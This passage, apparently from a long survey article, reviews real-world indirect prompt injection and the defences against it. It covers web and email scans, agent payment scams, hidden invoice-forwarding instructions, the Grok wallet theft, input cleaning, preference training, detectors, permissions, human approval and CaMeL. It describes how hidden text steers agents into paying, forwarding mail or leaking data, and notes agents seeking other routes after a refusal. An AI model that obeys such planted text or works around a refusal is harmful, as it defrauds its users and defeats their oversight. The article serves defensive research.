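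The researchers' explanation is that code and structure show a model that somebody hid the text, while in plain text it looks like part of the article. They warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models. Excluding the resulting errors would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The true correction may be larger, because long pages most affected the small models that followed the hidden instructions most often. But the snapshots caused few errors and had the same low rate, so the researchers' explanation is plausible.

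The plain-text rate may understate how often the model follows hidden instructions it receives. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so in some of those trials the model may never have received the instruction.

The two commercial models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of trials, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

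These rates are much lower than those for undefended agents in several benchmarks, mainly because the injections found on the web are crude. One asks the model to print a single word five million times, and refusing it does not show that a model can resist a competent attacker. The models also had no tools, so the trials could not test whether an agent would have deleted a file or sent an email. The trials included no Claude or Gemini models.

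### Google's scan

Google published a similar scan in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. They used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and then reviewed the results by hand.

Most of the instructions found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that would never finish loading. Some instructions were helpful, such as a request that AI summaries include relevant context. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise opens its report on web injections with a message asking AI agents not to follow the report's examples.

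Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and at least one was evidently an experiment by the site's owner. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google considered these unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. These findings agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, but the two scans are not independent evidence because both searched the same archive for similar phrases.

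The number of prompt injections that Google classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers, but it does not say how many there were. If the number rose only from 25 to 33, a single site adding text to all its pages could have caused the increase, which is less likely if it rose from 2,500 to 3,300. Crawls made three months apart also contain different pages, which may account for some of the change.

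### Websites that ask agents to pay

Some pages have a clearer criminal purpose. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with steps for an agent that can make payments. Another page tried to steer agents' payments to a donation link. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several domains suggested organised tools, though people copying text from each other could also explain it.

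The most detailed case is in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by early July 2026. Zscaler, which sells security services, found a site that posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. The site's creators had filled it with keywords so that it would appear high in search results. In hidden text, they told agents that buying a $3 licence would fix an error, and the page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. The same person or group had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

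Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. The four models that paid were two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler reports one result per model and doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so some of the other 22 might pay occasionally.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when its input also included other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. No model was fooled when its input also included the real site. An agent that checks important addresses against a second source should therefore be harder to deceive this way.

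Zscaler's tests show only that some models would have paid under generous conditions, although the company says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the licence fee, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. Even a payment equal to the fee would not prove that an agent had been deceived, because the site showed human visitors the same offer.

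The OECD database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless says that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The database labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, and nothing in Zscaler's report supports the claim.

### Hidden text aimed at email filters

Most of the hidden text that security companies find in email targets the filters that decide whether a message reaches the inbox. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example, a fake invoice from September 2025 containing invisible instructions for any language model that checked the message to classify it as harmless.

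Much of this hidden text contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two examples in May 2026. The senders had padded fraudulent emails with invisible passages from an Adidas newsletter and a romance novel, presumably so that a filter would mistake them for ordinary mail. Sublime calls this "indirect prompt injection", a much broader use of the term than researchers normally make. Its statement that such attacks make up almost all the prompt injection it sees is therefore not evidence that attackers often give models instructions. Bertiger and Wescott put the familiar kind of injection at less than 1%. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had seen a few dozen distinct cases of padding in one week, but had not seen it work.

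A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026) described something closer to a true injection in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. Emails designed to steal passwords contained text that imitated web browser data, followed by first-person sentences written as if the security model were describing its own rules. OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red also learned to imitate a model's private reasoning, so criminals seem to be trying an approach that can work. Sublime's own system still caught these emails.

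Invisible characters can also be a misleading sign of prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) searched email for the tag characters that researchers had used to hide instructions. Its first search kept matching messages with the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. After Microsoft excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches came from security software and from researchers testing the technique.

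On 9 February 2026, the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. It later peaked at 2.37 million, and the wave lasted until mid-May. The messages offered business loans, and their senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to hide those words from filters. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in the messages it sampled. The largest known criminal use of these characters was therefore to evade filters rather than to instruct AI. The millions of messages that nobody examined could still have included a few real injections.

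### Hidden text aimed at assistants

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott considered most attacks on agents that manage a mailbox to be proofs of concept. Reports of real attempts became more specific that autumn.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails. In October 2026 Barracuda described a campaign in more detail, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its account. Each email seemed to come from the recipient's own address and had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or password theft. If the recipient ignored it, hidden text could make their AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

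Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text that told the assistant to add a false task to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. The employee reading the summary would then make the change. Taking away the assistant's ability to send email would not prevent this attack, because the assistant only has to write a summary. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and his article mentions no victims.

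On 22 October 2026, Sublime observed an attempted invoice fraud in which the emails also contained an instruction in invisible characters. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and included a fake invoice for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a real cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's company, and they added a fake earlier conversation and a discount that was about to expire. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) is the fullest public account apart from Sublime's own.

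The hidden text was an instruction for any assistant reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. This is cleverer than trying to steal data, because a rule against sending mail to outsiders would not block it, and staff in accounts payable may be less suspicious of an invoice that the financial controller seems to have forwarded.

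It is much less clear that the instruction would have worked. Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting the email. Trent mentions no model that tried to forward the message. In Graves's experiments, models rarely decoded invisible characters without a hint, and this email apparently gave none. Trent does not say how many emails there were and reports no payments.

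Both companies profit from concern about these attacks. Barracuda sells email protection, as Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) describes, and Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* is a sales page. That page lists a post dated 21 October about protecting AI agents in the inbox. Sublime saw the invoice fraud the next day and published its report on 26 October. The number of reports may be growing partly because companies are looking harder for attacks they have started to sell protection against, though this is no reason to doubt that the emails existed.

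### A theft through Morse code

The best-documented loss happened in early May 2026, when somebody posted a message in Morse code on X that led xAI's chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. This entry is also AI-generated, but news reports, including several collected by the AI Incident Database, support it.

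Bankr, the service behind the trading bot, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that this wallet held a membership token, which appears to have widened its permission to make transfers. The attacker seems to have known about the token before posting the message.

The case shows that a disguised instruction can move real money, but it is a poor guide to the risk for most users. The wallet belonged to a chatbot's account, and a stranger could address the chatbot in public, so the attacker did not have to wait for a user to ask about a page or email containing the instruction. The dollar figures are estimates of what the tokens were worth, and selling 3 billion of them at once might bring in much less.

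### What the searches miss

Neither web scan could have found the Morse code message. Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login, and a search for English phrases does not match Morse code. Such a search also misses most instructions in other languages, images, ciphers or invisible characters. A careful attacker would be most likely to use these methods, so the scans probably find a larger share of the pranks than of the serious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

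A site can also show its hidden instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents, so the crawler that builds the archive would receive a clean page. An attacker has good reason to do this, since it also hides the instruction from security companies.

Researchers can't search private email the way they search the web, so the published cases of hidden instructions in email come from companies that scan their customers' mail. These cases include only what the companies detected. Shared documents, customer databases and workplace chats are even harder to study, although researchers have demonstrated several attacks on products through them.

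The largest gap in the evidence is what happened after an agent read hidden instructions. A web archive contains the page but no record of its visitors, and when an email filter blocks a message, nobody learns what the assistant would have done with it. Victims may not know either. If an assistant forwarded a false invoice and an employee paid it, the company would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud unless someone checked the original message for hidden text.

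Some website owners may already have better evidence of how often agents obey planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that worked as traps for bots, for example by telling an agent to visit a particular address and report the name of its model. Each visit to one of these addresses would suggest that an agent had read the instruction and obeyed it. If the owners published their logs, researchers could start to estimate how often this happens outside the laboratory.

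## Training models and filtering inputs

Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in places that browsers never display, so software could delete them before a model reads the page. Other defences train the model to ignore planted instructions, or use a detector to block pages that contain them. Many of these defences work well against fixed attacks but much worse against an attacker who can revise failed attempts.

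### Removing what people cannot see

The simplest kind of cleaning removes invisible tag characters, and AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* provides code for it. In some programming languages, the fragments left by one pass can join into a new invisible character, so the code repeats the removal until nothing changes. A minor side effect is that the model receives a plain black flag in place of the emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. Cisco points out that such a filter does not remove any other kind of disguise.

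Some other invisible characters are part of ordinary writing. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect. Modern languages such as Persian need them for correct spelling, as the Unicode editor Robin Leroy (2024) explained on a mailing list for C++ programmers. Without the non-joiner, the Persian for "I want to" is misspelled. The joiner also combines several emoji into one, so removing it can split a family emoji into separate people.

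*enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, deletes both characters from all outside text. This would hardly affect English text but would constantly misspell Persian words. A model can probably still understand the misspelled words, so the damage is greatest when the assistant copies text into a document or searches for an exact word.

A more careful cleaner would delete invisible characters only where valid text never has them. Variation selectors, for example, are invisible characters that choose between versions of the character before them. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, propose that Unicode declare several selectors in a row invalid. Software could then remove such runs without harming legitimate text.

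Filtering out look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "a", involves a similar trade-off. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured it in a study of software that detects AI-written text. Filtering with Unicode's full list of look-alikes removed 98.0% of the substituted letters but changed 15% of clean documents. Using a selected list of 47 pairs removed 61.8% and changed 3%.

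Cleaning can also remove parts of a web page that a visitor would not see. Guo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* on 6,200 pages in the style of social media, using language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The table shows how often a model followed the planted instruction. In the last column, the system used both kinds of cleaning and also had to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer.

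| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden page elements removed | Invisible characters removed | Both, plus citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

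Each kind of cleaning worked only on the hiding places it was meant for, and neither did much about labels for screen readers. Removing hidden elements added only about 3% to the time per question, and using both kinds of cleaning reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. The models are old, so the differences between columns are more informative than the rates.

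Of the attacks that still worked, 49% were visible instructions in the body of the page. Cleaning only removes differences between what the model receives and what a person sees, so it leaves visible instructions in place. A false refund total in a buyer's complaint would get through for the same reason.

Reducing a web page to what a person would see can remove evidence that a defence needs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The button led to an attacker's page, but the link's address appeared only in the pop-up's code, so a defence that looked only at the screenshot could not check where the button went.

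### Ranking whose instructions count

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above any text returned by a tool. If an email contradicts the user, the model should follow the user's instructions. It may still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the user's request. This makes the hierarchy more flexible than a strict separation of instructions and data, but the model has to judge which instructions fit.

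Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested commercial models that give tool text the lowest priority. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 0.2% against the newer GPT-5. The rate was 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on SEP, which adds harmless questions to a piece of data. When the researchers tried several ways of presenting the extra question, GPT-5 answered it in 52.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%.

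These models evidently haven't learned a general rule that text from a tool carries no authority. They may instead have learned to recognise instructions that conflict with the user's task or would do harm. That is arguably how the hierarchy is meant to work, since answering a trivia question harms nobody. But it protects less against an attacker who can make a harmful request look like part of the user's task. The low rates on AgentDojo may partly reflect training on similar attacks.

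### Preference training against injected text

*SecAlign* (2024), from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta, treats resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn. In a typical training example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish followed by a question about the history of yoga. The preferred response, y₁, is a recipe, and the rejected response, y₂, is about yoga. Training then minimises

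−log σ(β[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]),

where r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to response y, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model from the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely relative to the answer about yoga. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the inserted instruction determines the wrong answer.

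The original SecAlign training reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's context, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model sometimes returned nothing. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against the trained model, but this is weak evidence of security because the model completed so few tasks.

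Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning instead. It also trains the model on its own answers, whereas SecAlign used an older model's answers. With these changes, Llama completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. The increase in completed tasks was specific to this model, apparently because the training also corrected some of its faulty tool calls. On other measures of usefulness, the defended model lost at most 2.7 percentage points.

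In one test, this training made the model better at handling documents that contain instructions. The defended model rewrote commands without carrying them out 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. The method requires the software to mark untrusted text correctly, and it is much weaker against attacks tailored to the model. On another benchmark, 47.1% of attacks succeeded when the attacker used the model's internals to optimise the planted text.

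### When the attacker can adapt

Many other defences share preference training's weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

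The defences may still stop attackers who do not make that effort. The attackers in the study also had plenty of computing power, and the results don't show how much a successful attack would cost a criminal.

A year later, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar gap using injections collected mostly from real web pages. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. An automated attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text after each failure. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against five other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

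Many of these attacks only had to change the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in the simulated accounts or files, the attacks' success rates fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. Developers have therefore made progress in training models to resist the more dangerous kind of attack, though newer models now exist. The attacker also saw detailed feedback from the target, which someone planting text on a web page would not normally get.

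### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can train a model on the adaptive attacks that succeed against it, a method called adversarial training. OpenAI uses it for its products. After its automated attacker found a new class of attack on the Atlas browser, OpenAI trained a new version of the browser's agent on the successful attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after this training. The best-documented large-scale case is GPT-5.6, which was trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

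The main obstacle for everyone else is the amount of computation required. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an attacker by reinforcement learning often takes tens of thousands of queries to the target, and the resulting attacker may not work well on other models. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. To create each training example, one model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction in each of 30 rounds. The model in training responds to them, and a third model scores how far it obeyed. The best of the 240 attempts becomes the training example. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters.

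SecPO also changes the preference formula. SecAlign compares the model being trained with the original model's responses to the attacked text, although the original model is easy to fool. SecPO instead uses the original model's responses to the same text without the attack. Both formulas push the model in the same direction on any single example, but SecPO's pushes harder on examples where the injection had a large effect on the original model.

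The researchers saved the attacks from this run and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight processors. In the first, second and fourth rows of this table, an attack counts as successful if any of the attacker's attempts on a test case worked.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, attacker that searches for better wording, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
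| SEP, attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, attacker that searches for better wording, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The improvement is impressive, especially because the test attacks used different methods from the one in training. The protection also carried over to agents, although the training examples included none. Meta-SecAlign looked almost as good as SecPO in the third row, but hardly better than the original model in the fourth.

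The fourth row covers only 80 test cases, so 8.8% is seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%. The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also ran the attacks on their own defence, and its good early scores, like Meta-SecAlign's, may not hold up if other teams find better attacks.

### Detectors that read the text

A detector is a separate program that checks whether a page or email contains an injection, usually before the agent acts on it. It can be a large model instructed to look for attacks or a small one trained only for this job. It can fail by missing an attack or by flagging a harmless page.

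Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured both on 9,175 pairs of pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection. The researchers, some of whom work for the AI search company Perplexity, also trained a small detector called BrowseSafe-Guard on other pairs from the same collection. The table gives results for pages supplied as HTML. The rates of missed attacks were calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, since half of the pages contained an attack.

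| Detector | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 89% | 1.4% |

Most of the large models caught nearly every attack but also flagged many harmless pages. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as "click here to continue", which a detector has to distinguish from attempts to manipulate an agent. Opus 5.5 flagged pages less readily and missed far more attacks.

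BrowseSafe-Guard had the best combined result on the two measures and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the large models. But it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test. When it received the same pages as simplified text, it missed about 6% of attacks and its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4%. The collection also consists largely of pages that an earlier filter had flagged, so it probably contains few of the attacks that are hardest to detect.

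A detector can be useful even when it is the same model as the agent. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to look for attacks. Recognising an attack and resisting one during another task appear to be different skills.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A test set in which half of the pages contain attacks makes detectors look more useful than they would be on the open web. Suppose that an agent's users visit a million pages a day and that one page in 10,000 contains an injection. This is about 12 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found. A detector that misses 2% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean pages would produce:

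- 98 correct alarms, from the 100 pages with an injection;
- 9,999 false alarms, from the other 999,900 pages.

Only about 1% of the alarms would be real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of pages with an attack, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags. To make half of the alarms real in this example, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about one per 10,000 clean pages.

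A user whose agent reads 100 pages a day would get about one false alarm a day and encounter a real injection about once every 100 days. If each alarm blocked the page, the detector would often interrupt ordinary work. If the detector asked the user what to do, the user would soon learn to click "continue".

The effect appears in Perplexity's own data. To build their benchmark, Chen, Zhang and colleagues started from about 1.09 million distinct pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that either a detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Three large models then voted on these pages, and only 5.3% got enough votes to count as injections. The phrase list was a crude filter, which partly explains the low figure. But even if every confirmed injection had come from the detector, only about one in ten of the pages it flagged would have been an injection.

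Catching more attacks usually means more false alarms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding another detector to an existing set raised the number of false alarms on 339 harmless texts from three to 13 (0.9% to 3.8%). A high false-alarm rate is easier to tolerate if an alarm has only minor consequences, such as a slower second check. It also matters less where attacks are common, as they may be in a public contact form that criminals have started to target.

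### Probes that read internal activity

One type of detector, called a probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while processing a page, rather than the page's text. It adds little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. A probe might also detect a disguised instruction that a text filter cannot decode, since the model has to decode the instruction before it can follow it. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which for commercial models usually only the developer has.

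There is less public evidence on probes than on text classifiers. Anthropic's probes clearly helped in its coding tests, but the results do not show what share of individual attacks the probes missed or how often they would interrupt legitimate work.

The number of alarms a probe raises depends heavily on whether it looks for attempted attacks or successful ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) started with 2,000 attacks for each of two models, but only 747 succeeded against Qwen and 335 against Gemma. A probe that flagged every attempt would mostly flag text that the model was going to ignore. A probe that predicted whether the model would follow the attack would raise fewer alarms, but it could miss an attack that fails today and works after a small change. The study added revised attacks to get more successful examples, which raised the number of successes to 800 for Qwen and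 569 for Gemma.

Specially optimised text has also evaded detectors that read a model's internal activity, according to earlier research cited by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues.

### Detectors against adaptive attackers

The detector added in *Beyond Pattern Matching* caught 19 of 20 attacks when the attacker did not account for it, but none of the 20 after the attacker adapted them to evade it. The test was very small, but such a large drop is hard to attribute to chance.

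Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran a much larger test in November 2026 using the pop-ups with concealed destinations. It covered 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The defences included text and image detectors, checks on the agent's actions, and warnings in its instructions. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. On average, about 92% of the attacks got the agent to complete the harmful step, such as entering login details or downloading a file.

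These attacks resemble ordinary phishing more than a command to ignore the user, and many people would click on the same pop-ups. A detector that looks for suspicious instructions has trouble catching them because a request to sign in is usually genuine. Retraining one detector reduced successful attacks to zero but raised its false-alarm rate from 1.1% to at least 38.9%, so an agent using it would have to stop at more than a third of harmless pages.

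## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training and detectors will miss some attacks, so some defences restrict what an agent can do after it has been deceived. For example, an agent that types its user's password into a fake sign-in page does less damage if the password opens only one account and expires within an hour. Because these defences limit the harmful action itself, they work about equally well whether the planted text was plain English or invisible characters.

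### Access for one task

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to issue credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task and system, and to keep those credentials out of the model's context.

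Permissions alone often can't specify what an agent has been asked to do. In one example from an OpenAI guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. The guide therefore recommends a separate check close to the payment system, and warns against relying on a model's advice alone to stop actions that must never happen automatically.

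David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This would stop the inbox attack, but it would also prevent an assistant from reading a stranger's email and replying to it in the same session.

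Sandboxing means running an agent's commands in a closed-off part of a computer with limited access to files and the network. A sandbox protects everything outside it, but the agent can still misuse what is inside. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that requesting a public web address is harmless unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of permitted sites is therefore either too strict or insecure. EchoLeak, for example, sent data out through an approved domain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

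### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule builds on the conditions that Willison says together allow data theft, but property C also covers damage such as deleting files.

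Meta describes three ways an email assistant could comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most people would probably choose the last, since the first two make an email assistant much less useful. The safety of that option depends on who counts as trusted, because the hidden text in the invoice fraud that Sublime observed used an address that looked like it was inside the company.

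An agent can also switch between combinations. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer and can fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking.

### Whether people read what they approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 21 systems, 15 of which ask people to approve actions while the agent works. There is good evidence that people often approve these requests without reading them.

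Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this proves little by itself. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

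Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is very large. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after improvements.

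People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions one at a time accepted 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Each participant saw seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. People may pay more attention when bad requests are common. If so, approval would protect less well against prompt injection, since attacks are rare in normal use. Letting people write their own rules in advance did not help. In the study's first randomised sample, this blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions individually, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points.

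Some approval prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, based on its interviews, that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents often look for another route after a refusal, so rejecting one request may not stop the underlying action.

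Approval prompts are only one form of human oversight, since users can also interrupt an agent while it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting works well for a long programming task, but it comes too late for an email that the agent has already sent. A more promising approach is to ask people for approval much less often, which requires software that can identify safe actions.

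### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six ways to build more limited agents.

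| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
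| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and the reading model | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer if it is in the retrieved data |

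Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. The attacker cannot use the file to make the agent search for other files.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that drafts a reply to an attacker's email. Even if the plan is fixed, hidden text could make the assistant look up additional private information and conceal it in the reply. Fixing the plan therefore isn't enough to prevent leaks when one of its actions sends data out.

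### The inbox example with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM design with rules about where data may go. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a detailed account of how it works. In the inbox example, where the user wants a summary of the day's email, it would work as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages, has a second model summarise them, and shows the user the result.
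2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the messages and records where they came from. The planning model never sees them.
3. The second model reads the messages, including the attacker's paragraph. It may be fooled, but it has no tools and can only return text. The software records that this text is derived from the emails.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the data involved against the security rules. The program contains no command to send email, so the attacker's paragraph can't cause one to run.

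The rules matter more if the user asks the assistant to reply to a supplier with the information the supplier wants. The program must now search the inbox and send a message, so planted text could try to get a confidential contract into the reply. In systems of this kind, each piece of data can carry a list of the people allowed to read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that data derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists:

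readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

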